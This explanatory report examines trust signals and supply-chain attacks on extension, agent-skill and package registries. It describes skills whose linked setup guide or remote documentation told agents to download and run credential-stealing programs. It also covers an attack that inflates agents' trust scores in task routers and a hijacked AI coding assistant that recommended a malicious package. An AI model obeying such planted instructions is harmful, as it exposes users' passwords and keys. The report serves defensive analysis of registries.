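In August 2026, Google announced that it would end the "Featured" programme later in the year. Bay (2026) wrote in *Chrome Web Store updates* that higher standards across the store had made the badge a less meaningful sign of quality, and that developers felt pressure to get it. Google gave no figures for the improvement. It now recommends ratings as the strongest signal of an extension's quality, and will give more weight to recent reviews when calculating them. Ratings may help users find extensions that work well, but they protect poorly against theft, since the malware that Hsu and colleagues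 studied had a median rating of almost 5.

Google also introduced less visible tiers, based on how many extensions a publisher can list. New publishers can list two by default, and Google raises the limit for those whose existing extensions are good and widely used. This makes it harder to flood the store from one account, though an attacker with many accounts could still do it.

### Who gains from a lenient seal

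A certifier that charges applicants has a reason to be lenient, because strict standards discourage new applications and renewals. Lenient standards also affect who applies, an effect economists call adverse selection. A famous company gains little from a seal because people already trust it, whereas an unknown company with bad intentions may gain a lot.

Suppose applying for a badge costs a thief $500, and having the badge would let the thief steal an extra $2,000. If the certifier catches a share r of dishonest applicants, applying is profitable when:

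(1 − r) × $2,000 > $500

Dishonest applicants will keep applying whenever r, the share of them that the certifier catches, is below 75%. A certifier that catches half of them will therefore keep receiving their applications and will approve the other half. One that catches 80% will lose most of these applications, so stricter checks can deter dishonest applicants as well as catch them.

Anthropic charges nothing for a directory listing and says it never will, so it has no fees to gain from being lenient. But free listings also mean a thief has almost nothing to lose by applying, and may try even if the chance of approval is small. Anthropic still has some reason to be lenient, because a larger directory makes Claude more useful, but a harmful connector would damage its reputation.

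### Edelman's study of web seals

Adverse selection is usually hard to measure because nobody can see which applicants are dishonest. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, measured it among websites that displayed seals from TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, which certified sites' privacy practices.

A seal should increase a user's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. This follows from Bayes' rule, where t means that a site is trustworthy, u that it is untrustworthy, and s that it has the seal:

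P(t | s) = P(s | t) × P(t) / [P(s | t) × P(t) + P(s | u) × P(u)]

The expression in square brackets is an average of the two groups' certification rates, weighted by each group's size. So the result is higher than P(t), the chance before anyone sees the seal, only if P(s | t) is greater than P(s | u).

Edelman took about half a million popular sites from a large American internet provider's data and matched them with the certifiers' membership lists. Edelman judged the sites' trustworthiness using automated tests by SiteAdvisor, a security company. SiteAdvisor entered a different email address in each web form to see how much junk mail followed, and installed downloaded programs on virtual computers to check for spyware. It also looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites.

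| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. About 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.17% of trustworthy ones. Most certified sites were still trustworthy, but the seal was a reason for slightly more caution.

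Certified sites may have done worse because they were more complex and so had more ways to fail the tests. Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, and TRUSTe's result was still significantly worse. It also remained worse after Edelman adjusted for a site's traffic and whether its address ended in .com or .org. The size of the gap is less certain, because in Edelman's historical data 3.4% of all 1,554 TRUSTe members in January 2006 were classed as untrustworthy, a lower rate than among the 924 on the internet provider's list.

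TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of Edelman's findings. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims are consistent with Edelman's findings, because the certified sites could still have been worse than the average website.

A better objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe never promised. For example, the seal's rules did not limit how much email a site could send, and Edelman found that giving an address to one certified site, Maxmoolah.com, led to 485 emails a week. Edelman replied that users seem to take seals as a general sign of good business practice, a problem agent badges share. Edelman also disclosed a seat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*. That is a reason to repeat the study independently, though the automated tests left less room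 for personal judgement than hand-scoring would have.

BBBOnLine did better, but the difference from uncertified sites was not statistically significant because it had only three untrustworthy sites. The evidence is weaker still for sites with forms or downloads. Edelman writes that BBBOnLine's advantage persisted among them, but the seal's figure in the paper's table is negative and also not significant.

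TRUSTe charged applicants up to $7,999 a year and BBBOnLine up to $7,000, so fees alone can't explain the difference. BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. It had reportedly revoked only two certifications in ten years, and had not required any member to make a change in response to any of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003.

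Edelman suggests that many users are slow to learn to ignore such a seal, so worse members can exploit the reputation that good early members gave it. If users did ignore the seal, companies would stop paying for it. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by Edelman's measure, and the untrustworthy share mostly rose after 2000. This supports the theory, but Edelman judged the early members by their later behaviour because no earlier test results existed.

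### When tiers work

The best argument for tiers is that reviewers' time is scarce. A team of five could review every ClawHub skill in about a year at nine minutes each, or use the same time to review the most popular tenth at 90 minutes each. The longer review would be much more likely to catch a few harmful lines, and would cover almost half of what people download. An attacker who faked downloads to get a skill into the top tenth would also subject it to the longer review.

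Popularity shouldn't be the only criterion, because a little-used skill that can read passwords may be more dangerous than a popular one that changes colours. A registry still needs to check the remaining 90% automatically, since many attacks begin with a new skill that has few users.

A tier can mislead users unless its criteria are public and specify what the reviewers did not check. Anthropic does this well by putting its disclaimer, "isn't a security audit", on the page that explains the label. TRUSTe instead put its disclaimer in its terms and conditions, which prohibited users from relying on its certifications.

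Certification should also expire, either after a fixed period or when the extension changes. Docker's process is stronger than a yearly renewal because each new commit needs a new review. For a connector that runs on its developer's computers, an operator would have to repeat the tests regularly and without warning. These audits shouldn't depend on complaints, because users can't report thefts they haven't noticed.

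Finally, certifiers should face a penalty for mistakes. Suppose a careful review costs $300 more than a quick one and catches one more dishonest applicant per 50 reviews. Each extra catch then costs $15,000, so a certifier that cared only about money would pay for careful reviews only if a mistake cost it more than that. If only 0.16% of applicants were dishonest, each extra catch would cost $187,500.

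Edelman proposes making certifiers liable for negligence, or requiring them to publish complaints about the sites they certify. Liability would give certifiers a strong reason to be careful, but it might make them raise their fees or certify only famous companies. Publishing complaints would be cheaper and would let outsiders check the certifiers' work, although it would also fail to reveal hidden theft.

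### A small catalogue or an open registry

Careful review limits how many extensions a catalogue can offer. DirJournal (2026) counted 369 connectors in Anthropic's directory in June 2026, when ClawHub had over 65,000 skills. These counts aren't directly comparable, since a single connector can contain many tools and many skills are near-duplicates. Still, someone who uses an obscure calendar service is much more likely to find an extension for it on ClawHub.

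Review also causes delays. When Edelman studied BBBOnLine, it had issued only 631 privacy seals and had a backlog of applicants. It later stopped accepting new applicants to the programme, apparently because few sites had joined. Bay reports that a surge in submissions lengthened reviews at the Chrome Web Store in 2026, before Google changed its process. Anthropic says its review times depend on the length of the queue.

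Users who can't find what they need may go elsewhere. Anthropic lets them add an unlisted connector by entering its address, and DeepSeek lets them add outside indexes. Outside sources can be riskier. The 2019 Android study found unwanted-app rates of 0.6% for Google Play and 3.8% for websites. At those rates, 100 people who each installed eight apps from Google Play and two from websites would get about 12.4 unwanted apps in total, 7.6 of them from the websites.

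If Google Play halved its rate of unwanted apps, the total would fall to 10. If the rate stayed the same but each person got one more app from Google Play instead of a website, the total would fall to 9.2. A catalogue can therefore sometimes protect people better by covering more of what they need than by becoming stricter.

That works only if the operator can add extensions without lowering its standards. The Better Business Bureau scrutinized the roughly 50,000 members with its Reliability seal less closely than the few hundred with its privacy seal, and Edelman found the Reliability members somewhat less trustworthy.

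## Reputation laundering: sold, stored and borrowed trust

Ratings, badges and download counts describe an extension's past. Reputation laundering means attaching that past to something that didn't earn it, such as a new owner, a new version or a different kind of work. Whitewashing gets rid of a bad record, while laundering makes use of a good one. Attackers have at least five ways to do it:

- buying an extension that people already trust
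- building up trust for years before turning on users
- taking over from a maintainer who wants to stop
- copying a popular product
- earning a good record at one kind of work and using it to get another

The record can be genuine in every case, so catching more fake reviews and false downloads wouldn't stop these attacks.

### QuickLens and ShotBird

QuickLens was a Chrome extension for searching whatever was on the screen with Google Lens, and ShotBird took screenshots. The same developer made both. According to The Hacker News, QuickLens had about 7,000 users and ShotBird 800. The developer offered QuickLens for sale on ExtensionHub on 11 October 2025, two days after publishing it. The owner's address on the store page changed on 1 February 2026, and a malicious update followed on 17 February.

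The search tool kept working after the update, but the extension now also removed security headers, which websites send to browsers to limit what outside code can do on their pages. Every five minutes it contacted a server for new code, which it ran on each page the user opened. That code never appeared in the extension's files, where a scanner might have found it.

ShotBird's change of owner is slightly less certain. An archived store page from 9 December 2025 shows the original developer's email address, but by March 2026 the page listed a different one. monxresearch-sec (2026), in *From a Sophisticated Browser-Extension Supply-Chain Compromise to a VibeCoded Twist*, therefore calls the transfer "apparent". The extension began showing fake Chrome update messages on the sites people visited. Windows users who ran the "update" also installed a program that targeted the passwords saved in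 their browser. ShotBird itself recorded what people typed into forms, including card numbers. Its store page was unavailable by 9 March, after the researcher reported the extension.

Google gave ShotBird a "Featured" badge in January 2025, and eSecurity Planet's *Chrome Extension Hijacked to Push ClickFix Malware* reports that QuickLens had also held one, but neither badge covered a change of owner.

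Both extensions were small, but the same thing has happened to larger ones. Krebs on Security (2020) traced a malicious link on a health insurer's website to Page Ruler, an extension with about 400,000 downloads that its developer had sold a few years earlier. Page Ruler detected when users were writing in website editing systems and silently added code to what they wrote, so the harm could reach visitors to the site who had never installed the extension.

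### ShadyPanda

A patient attacker can build a good record instead of buying one. In late 2025, Koi described a group it calls ShadyPanda, which had published Chrome and Edge extensions for seven years. Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda’s Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* explains that the 4.3 million total combines two operations. Only the smaller one clearly depended on stored trust.

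That operation used five extensions with about 300,000 users, or 7% of the total. The group had uploaded three of them in 2018 and 2019. One, Clean Master, had over 200,000 installations, behaved properly for about five years and gained both "Featured" and "Verified" status. In mid-2024, the group issued an update that Chrome and Edge installed automatically, giving it a backdoor into every browser that had one of the five. The extensions then began downloading new code every hour, as Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users* also reports.

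The other 4 million installations belonged to five Edge extensions that Clean Master's publisher released in 2023. WeTab, a new-tab page that accounted for 3 million of those installations, collected users' browsing history, searches and mouse clicks. This looks more like ordinary spyware that got through review than trusted software that later became malicious.

Koi linked the operations through shared servers, similar code signing and the same ways of disguising code. It is less clear whether the group was already planning the attack in 2018 or ran honest extensions at first and later decided to exploit them. Users couldn't have told the difference, because the extensions would have had the same five clean years in either case.

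Google reviews updates, so Koi slightly overstates the problem when it blames stores for checking code at submission and then trusting it. Still, the malicious versions stayed in the stores for over a year.

### Event-stream and XZ Utils

Some attackers get a trusted project without paying for it. Dominic Tarr had lost interest in event-stream, his popular JavaScript package on npm. In *statement on event-stream compromise*, Tarr (dominictarr, 2018) explained that he had written the code to learn and have fun, and warned that many other packages were probably now a burden to their authors.

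A user called right9ctrl offered to help. According to *The event-stream vulnerability*, a summary from the open-source software foundation CNCF, right9ctrl made several useful contributions before Tarr handed over the package. eWeek's *Node.js Event-Stream Hack Exposes Supply Chain Security Risks* quotes Tarr: "He emailed me and said he wanted to maintain the module".

In September 2018, right9ctrl made event-stream depend on another package, flatmap-stream, which delivered the malicious code. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident*, its security team heard about it on 26 November. Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018) puts downloads in the meantime at 8 million. Very few of those can have led to a theft, because the code worked only when it ran alongside software from Copay, a bitcoin wallet.

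The attack on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, took much longer. An account called Jia Tan began sending useful patches in late 2021. In 2022, other accounts complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed its only maintainer, Lasse Collin, to accept help. Nobody has matched those accounts to real people, and they may well have been a small Sybil attack. Collin gradually gave Jia Tan more control, including the right to publish releases. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on many Linux servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor a month later while investigating why logins took about half a second longer than usual. By then, only a few Linux distributions had adopted that version, mostly in test editions.

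A registry that checked identities by email address or account age would have accepted both attackers. Their contributions were also real, so someone reading their earlier work would have had little reason to suspect them.

### What an honest record is worth

The incentive to sell or misuse a good record is fairly simple to calculate. Suppose an extension earns its publisher an honest income of h dollars a month, and the publisher values a dollar next month at d dollars today. The discount d is a little below 1, because people prefer money sooner and because the income might stop. All the income from now on is worth:

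h + h × d + h × d² + … = h / (1 − d)

At $500 a month and a monthly discount factor of 0.98, the publisher's future income is worth 500 / 0.02 = $25,000 today. A publisher who cares only about money stays honest as long as an attack, or a buyer's offer, is worth less than that. For an extension with 7,000 users, as QuickLens had, $25,000 is about $3.60 per user. An attacker who paid that price could recover it all by emptying one cryptocurrency wallet that held at least $25,000.

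Honesty is worth much less to a publisher who is losing interest. If the publisher expects to give up soon and the discount drops to 0.90, the same income is worth only $5,000. An extension that earns nothing and takes $50 of unpaid work a month is worth −$2,500 to its owner, who is better off giving it away. Tarr's decision and the shortage of people willing to maintain free software both make sense in these terms.

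Waiting costs an attacker less than one might expect, partly because the attacker can earn honest income in the meantime. Suppose an extension will have enough users in five years to make an attack worth $100,000. At the same discount, that attack is worth about $29,800 today. Honest income of $500 a month during the wait adds about $17,600, for a total of $47,400, nearly twice what the honest publisher gets. A six-month wait, such as the one for Visual Studio Code's blue check, reduces the value of an attack by only 11%.

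Many publishers also care about their users, their reputation or staying out of prison, and would turn down offers of far more than $25,000. But a dishonest buyer needs only one publisher willing to sell, and that publisher may not know what the buyer is planning.

In *What's in a Name?* (1999), the economist Steven Tadelis modeled the sale of reputations by firms whose only asset is their name. Customers know a name's record but can't see when it changes hands, so a good name has a price. Tadelis showed that good firms can't be the only buyers of good names. If they were, customers would trust a sold name as much as before, and bad firms would gain from buying one too.

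Extensions are more attractive to a malicious buyer than most shops would be, because the new owner can send an update to every user on the first day instead of waiting for customers to come back.

### The copied Paperclip skills

Copying a popular product can take just a few days. Paperclip is an AI tool whose developers publish a set of skills on GitHub. On 2 July 2026, an account called karli-paperclip set up a GitHub organisation named getpaperclipai, which is easy to confuse with the real paperclipai, and copied the whole project into it. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs what happened next:

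1. On 5 July, the copied skills appeared on skills.sh, still identical to the originals. One already showed 2,264 installs.
2. On 6 July, the attacker added malicious code elsewhere in the project but left the skills alone.
3. On 11 July, the attacker added a setup guide in seven places. It told agents to download a program and run it. That day, the skills reached eighth place on the skills.sh trending list.
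4. Late on 1 August, Zenity noticed them. GitHub and Vercel, the company that runs skills.sh, removed them within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity.

The program searched for passwords and keys in more than 100 places on the user's computer. The main skill files described ordinary tasks, and an agent opened the setup guide only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. Some of the skills referred the agent to another skill, which referred it to the guide, and didn't contain the harmful command themselves. A scanner that checked each main file separately could therefore have passed every one.

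By 2 August, skills.sh displayed over 1.7 million installs for the whole family of skills. This total adds up several skills from one project, and Zenity stresses that it isn't a count of people. Automated downloads may also have contributed, since 2,264 installs is a lot for a three-day-old copy. Nobody knows how many users lost anything.

Zenity sells security for agents, as The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* points out. However, archived pages confirm that the skills were trending, and two large companies acted on the report within a day.

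The same attacker also uploaded two malicious packages to PyPI, the main registry for Python code. Researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, whereas the skills lasted 22 days after they turned malicious. This suggests that far fewer people were checking new skills than new Python packages, although the comparison isn't quite fair because the Python packages contained the malware itself and the skills only pointed agents to it. Zenity (2026) also found a different malicious skill that spent several months on a popular registry, got over 250,000 installs and became one of its top 150 skills.

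### AIR's test skill

In June 2026, the security company AIR tested how much trust a new skill could borrow. It built a skill called brand-landingpage that offered to design web pages with Stitch, a real Google tool. The Hacker News (2026) reports that AIR then submitted the skill to a GitHub collection of 156 skills with around 36,000 stars. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, and the skill then appeared with the collection's star count. AIR also paid for an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers.

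The skill's files contained nothing harmful. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) examines the copy still on GitHub in September. Its instructions told the agent to treat the online Stitch documentation as the "ground truth", to install the Stitch software if it was missing, and not to trouble the user with technical details. Hoppe notes that an honest author might have written the same instructions for a new tool. The only problem was the documentation's address, which belonged to AIR instead of Google.

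At first, that address led to Google's real documentation. Every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's, NVIDIA's and the ones skills.sh uses, marked the skill as safe. Once enough people had installed it, AIR replaced the page with instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address.

AIR counted about 26,000 agents this way, some of them on company accounts, but nobody else has confirmed the figure. AIR was about to launch a marketplace for checked skills, so it had a commercial reason to make the problem look large. The method is better established than the number, because Hoppe could inspect the file and, as The Hacker News notes, another security company, Trail of Bits, had got malicious skills past several of the same scanners three weeks earlier.

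SiliconANGLE reports that AIR also counted over 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million installations, that take instructions from unverified outside sources. These add-ons could change as AIR's skill did, but most of them probably never will. It is normal for a skill to link to current documentation, since a copy in its own files would soon be out of date.

### A good record at the wrong task

Trust can also carry over from one kind of work to another. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) studied this among agents that compete for tasks. It didn't test extensions, but a registry would face a similar problem if it trusted a publisher's password manager because the publisher's colour themes were popular.

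Xia and Wang study routers, programs that give each task to the agent with the highest trust score. Agents have different strengths, so a single score for each agent can send a task to the wrong agent. Xia and Wang used published results for 14 agents on AppWorld, a test of tasks in everyday apps. The best agent for phone tasks was not the best for payments or music. Picking the best agent for each app, rather than the best overall, raised the average result from 0.743 to 0.784.

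Separate scores need more evidence, and an agent may have done only a few tasks of each kind. The router can fill the gaps by borrowing evidence from related tasks:

trust in an agent for task type k = Σ(W × n × o) / Σ(W × n)

Each sum covers all task types. For each type, n is the number of tasks the agent has done and o is its average result, from 0 to 1. W is the weight given to that type as evidence about type k. Direct evidence has a weight of 1, and Xia and Wang gave evidence from related tasks a weight of 0.1.

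Suppose an honest agent has done 24 phone tasks with an average of 0.8 and 24 note-taking tasks with an average of 0.9. Its score for phone tasks is:

(24 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 24 × 0.9) / (24 + 0.1 × 24) = 0.81

An attacker has never done a phone task but has completed one easy note-taking task perfectly. Its score for phone tasks is:

(0.1 × 1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1) = 1

The attacker now gets all the phone tasks. The weight of 0.1 cancels out, so lowering it to 0.01 makes no difference. The number of note-taking tasks also cancels out, so limiting how many an agent can use as evidence doesn't help either.

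Xia and Wang ran this attack on the AppWorld results. They measured regret, the gap in true ability between the best available agent and the one the router chose. Regret rose from 0 to 0.94, out of a maximum of 1, because the router had replaced an excellent agent with one that couldn't do phone tasks at all. The attack also distorted a check that operators could use to decide whether separate scores are worthwhile, turning a real gain of 0.19 into an apparent loss of 0.06.

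Three of the four defences they compared failed:

- The router borrowed only between tasks on which the agents' results were correlated. Note-taking and phone results were strongly correlated among honest agents, so it still borrowed.
- The router capped how much evidence an agent could borrow. The attacker still got a perfect score.
- The router flagged agents with a perfect record on one task and none on the other. This identified the attackers, but the flag alone didn't stop the router from choosing them.

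The fourth defence, an evidence gate, stopped the router from borrowing trust for any agent that had never done the task. This brought regret back to 0 and left honest agents' scores useful.

An attacker can get through the gate by attempting one phone task and failing. It then needs many more good note-taking results to make up for the failure, and in the tests 64 were enough, since 6.4 / 7.4 = 0.86. With two failures, 64 were too few, since 6.4 / 8.4 = 0.76. Xia and Wang call the extra tasks a steep cost, but that depends on the price of a note-taking task, and an attacker has no reason to fail twice. The tests also assumed that the attacker fails at phone tasks. By the same formula, an attacker that passed one easy phone task would again have a perfect score.

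The attack would take more work if every agent started with a few imaginary results, as in a Bayesian average. With two imaginary results of 0.5, the attacker's single note-taking task gives a score of 0.52. The attacker would need 28 perfect note-taking tasks to overtake the honest agent.

A program checked every result in this study, so the attacker's record was accurate for the results it covered. Signed receipts or proof of payment would therefore not have prevented the attack. For extensions, the equivalent of the gate would be a rule that a publisher's record with extensions that can't read private data doesn't count towards one that reads email or passwords.

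### What a registry can do when an owner changes

Banning transfers would be a mistake. Snyk points out that they are common in open source and keep projects going after the original authors leave. Bans are also hard to enforce. npm told the maintainer of the koa-router package that offering it for sale broke npm's terms, but the package went to a new maintainer anyway. When npm wrote about the case, it knew of no malicious code in the package.

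A registry could instead reset an extension's scores when it changes hands. This would protect people who were thinking of installing it, but it would have done nothing for the 7,000 people who already had QuickLens, because the attack reached them through an automatic update. A full reset would also throw away useful information. If 200 people say that a calendar skill handles time zones correctly, that stays true until someone changes the code. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the ratings, show the transfer date beside them, and remove the publisher badge, since it describes a person or company that has left.

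There is also an argument for letting reputations keep some of their resale value. In *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (2002), Tadelis argued that people who can sell a good name have a reason to look after it until they leave. A publisher who plans to stop next month may have only about $500 of honest income left to lose by misbehaving. If the publisher could also sell the extension for $20,000, the loss would be about $20,500. However, the highest bidder may be someone who plans to steal from the extension's users.

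Telling users about the new owner would have been more useful in the QuickLens case. According to *The Ownership Transfer Blind Spot*, from the security company Spin.AI, users saw nothing change and security teams could not see the transfer. A registry could hold back the new owner's first update until each user accepts it, and an agent that updates its own skills could ask its user before installing it. Many people would click "accept" without thinking, and few could judge an owner known only as support@doodlebuggle.top. But a company's security staff could block the update for every employee, and researchers would know which new versions to examine first.

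The registry could also review the new owner's first updates by hand. If 2% of ClawHub's 65,175 skills changed hands in a year and each review took 90 minutes, one full-time reviewer could handle them all. A reviewer who looked only for code that steals passwords might have missed the problem with QuickLens, because the harmful code came from a server. It would have been much easier to notice that QuickLens removed security headers and requested outside code every five minutes.

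A buyer could release a few harmless updates first and wait for the extra attention to end. Sellers can also avoid the rules by handing over a password or selling the company that owns the account, and a harsh reset would encourage this. The registry would then have to look for indirect signs, such as a new contact address, a new signing key or logins from another country.

None of these measures would have applied to ShadyPanda, the Paperclip copies or AIR's skill, because no trusted extension changed owners. It would therefore be better to review any update that adds a server, a permission or an instruction to install something, whoever owns the extension.

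AIR's attack needs a different remedy, because the skill's files never changed. A registry could save a copy of each page that a skill tells agents to follow, then check the page regularly for changes. An attacker might still show the registry one page and agents another. Requiring publishers to include installation instructions in the skill would be safer, because pinning would then lock the instructions too.

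## Removal, version control and the record of npm and PyPI

A registry that misses a malicious version can limit the damage by removing that version quickly, and users can protect themselves by controlling which version they install. npm and PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python code, have long relied on both methods, and a series of attacks in 2025 and 2026 tested them.

Anyone with an account can publish on npm or PyPI, and nobody has to review a new version first. The ordinary npm publishing command makes a version available to everyone immediately, as The Hacker News' *npm Adds 2FA-Gated Publishing and Package Install Controls Against Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) explains. Developers' tools may then install it automatically, along with any packages it depends on.

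PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports 700 to 800 new projects a day. PyPI relies on outside researchers to scan them and on users to report malware. This open model lets developers share and fix code quickly, but it also means some people may install a malicious version before anyone notices.

### LiteLLM, from upload to quarantine

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets programs use language models from many companies. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the attack to an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner. That compromise exposed a secret token for publishing LiteLLM.

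PyPI's figures show what happened next:

1. The new versions began stealing passwords, keys and files from computers that installed them.
2. The first report from a user arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. PyPI received 13 reports in total.
3. PyPI quarantined the project 1 hour 12 minutes after the first report, which blocked further installations.
4. The malicious versions had been available for about two and a half hours, and people and automated systems had downloaded them over 119,000 times.

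That is about 780 downloads a minute. If the rate was steady, roughly 62,000 came before the first report and 56,000 between the report and the quarantine. The number of victims was probably much lower, because automated build systems can download the same package many times.

The malware was discovered partly by luck. According to BestHub's *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes*, engineer Callum McMahon noticed it when his computer stopped responding. An MCP plugin in his code editor had automatically fetched the latest LiteLLM, and the malware had started about 11,000 processes, apparently by mistake. A less disruptive version might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

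Three days later, the same campaign reached telnyx, another Python package. PyPI quarantined it automatically, using a system that gives extra weight to reports from trusted reporters and acts only once enough of them have reported a problem. The malicious versions were still available for 3 hours 42 minutes, because the first report took 1 hour 45 minutes to arrive and the quarantine took almost two hours more.

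Weighted reports are harder to abuse than ClawHub's rule of hiding any skill that three users report. Someone with three accounts could hide a rival's skill under that rule, whereas opening more accounts on PyPI doesn't make any of them a trusted reporter.

### Shai-Hulud and the attacks of 2026

In September 2025, Shai-Hulud, a worm (malware that copies itself from one victim to the next), began spreading through npm. When developers installed an infected package, the worm stole their keys and infected more packages. *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) reports that GitHub, which owns npm, removed over 500 compromised packages and blocked uploads containing known traces of the malware. A new version of the worm appeared in November.

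Several attacks in 2026 were larger or hit more popular packages. The table uses figures from PyPI for LiteLLM, Tafani-Dereeper (2026) for axios, Halting Problems' *Mini Shai-Hulud Self-Propagating Software Supply Chain Worm* for TanStack, Likhith (2026) for ChainDrop, and Mascellino's *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets* (2026) for Red Hat.

| Date in 2026 | Target | Scale |
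|---|---|---|
| 24 March | LiteLLM, on PyPI | 2 versions, over 119,000 downloads |
| 31 March | axios, on npm | 2 versions of a package with over 100 million weekly downloads, available for about 3 hours |
| 11 May | TanStack, on npm | 84 versions of 42 packages, published in 6 minutes |
| Early June | Red Hat's official namespace on npm | 32 packages |
| 4 August | keyv and other npm packages (the ChainDrop worm) | 444 packages and 2,212 versions in under 4 hours |

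Other counts for ChainDrop differ. CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages* reports that the security company Aikido found at least 868 packages but only about 1,380 versions. Likhith counted on the first day, while the worm was still spreading, which may explain why that count has fewer packages but not why it has more versions. The two billion monthly installs in the title of Muncaster (2026), *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, are the packages' normal installs, not infections.

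ChainDrop was a variant of Shai-Hulud. Microsoft describes how it spread:

1. A developer installed an infected package, and npm ran the malware before the installation finished.
2. The malware searched the computer for keys, including tokens for publishing on npm.
3. If it found one, it listed every package that the token's owner could publish.
4. It added itself to the latest version of each package, raised the version number slightly and published the result.
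5. Other developers' tools could then install these versions as routine updates.

A simple formula shows when a worm like this will grow:

new infected packages per infected package = i × t × p

Here i is the number of installations before removal, t is the share of them that expose a usable publishing token, and p is the number of packages each token can publish. Suppose there are 1,000 installations, one in 500 exposes a token, and each token can publish 10 packages. Each infected package then leads to 1,000 × 1/500 × 10 = 20 more. Removal alone would stop the growth only if the registry removed each infected version before its fiftieth installation. Alternatively, the registry could make tokens harder to steal or less useful.

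### How a good reputation spreads malware

The packages that ChainDrop infected had the kind of record that earns a high trust score. Elastic Security Labs reports that keyv was downloaded over 600 million times in the month before the attack. The attackers took over its maintainer's GitHub account, which did not change the project's age or popularity, so a score based on those would have been just as high for the malicious version as for the last safe one.

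The reputation also helped the malware spread, because many developers already used the packages and had little reason to question an update. A thief choosing between two accounts would usually steal the one whose packages had more users. Download counts therefore also indicate how many people a stolen account could harm, so registries have reason to guard popular accounts more strictly.

Attackers put a lot of work into stealing the axios account. According to its developers' account, which Openwall (2026) quotes, they deceived the lead maintainer with a fake Slack workspace and a Microsoft Teams meeting, then took control of the maintainer's computer. (The attackers behind event-stream and XZ Utils had persuaded maintainers to share control instead.)

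The attackers put the malware in a separate package, plain-crypto-js, which the malicious versions of axios installed. It downloaded a program for controlling the computer remotely. Koi found that the attackers had first published plain-crypto-js as a clean copy of a real library, to give it a history, and added the malware about 18 hours later. SecureLayer7's *Axios NPM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) puts the first confirmed infection 89 seconds after the malicious axios release.

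Well-resourced groups can be behind thefts like this. In August, Amazon linked four npm attacks to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean hacking group (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Amazon Links Four npm Supply-Chain Attacks to North Korea’s Sapphire Sleet*).

Agents can add to the problem by recommending malicious packages. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes an intrusion at a company in which an attacker hijacked a session with an AI coding assistant. The assistant recommended a malicious PyPI package, and after someone installed it, the attacker used stolen access to spread Shai-Hulud across about 100 of the company's internal code repositories.

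### What logins and signatures prove

Two-factor login requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code or a physical key. PyPI has required it for publishers since the start of 2024, but LiteLLM's attackers didn't need to log in because they had a publishing token. ChainDrop checked whether stolen npm tokens could bypass the second factor.

Attackers may also try to lock the real owner out of an account. Since June 2026, GitHub has made high-impact npm accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code. United Nations University's *When Trust Becomes a Weapon* reports that the axios attacker changed the maintainer's email address before publishing, so this rule might have stopped the attack. An attacker who knew about the rule could avoid changing the address.

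Trusted publishing removes the need for a long-lived token. A maintainer sets the registry to accept releases from a particular automated workflow, which gets a short-lived token instead. A provenance attestation is a signed record of which source code and workflow produced a package. Together, trusted publishing and attestations help users confirm that a release came through the project's normal process.

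The axios attack shows that a missing trusted-publishing record can help identify a malicious release. Datadog Security Labs notes that the genuine version 1.14.0 came through trusted publishing, while the attacker published version 1.14.1 directly from the stolen account. An installation tool that required trusted publishing would have rejected the attacker's version.

A valid provenance record is much weaker evidence of safety. In the keyv attack, the attackers added malicious files to the project's source code and made a release, so the project's normal workflow built and signed the malware. On 28 August, attackers published ten malicious versions of another npm package, and Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) found that all ten had valid provenance. The signatures correctly identified how the packages were built but couldn't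 show whether the code was safe.

Since May 2026, npm has also offered staged publishing, which holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with a second factor, so a stolen publishing token alone is not enough to release malware. A maintainer would probably notice a request to approve an unexpected release, though approval doesn't prove that the maintainer read the code.

npm version 12 also stops packages from running scripts during installation unless the user approves them. This would block ChainDrop's usual starting point, but not every attack. In a compromise of the AsyncAPI packages that Microsoft (2026) identified on 14 July, the malware ran when a program loaded the package.

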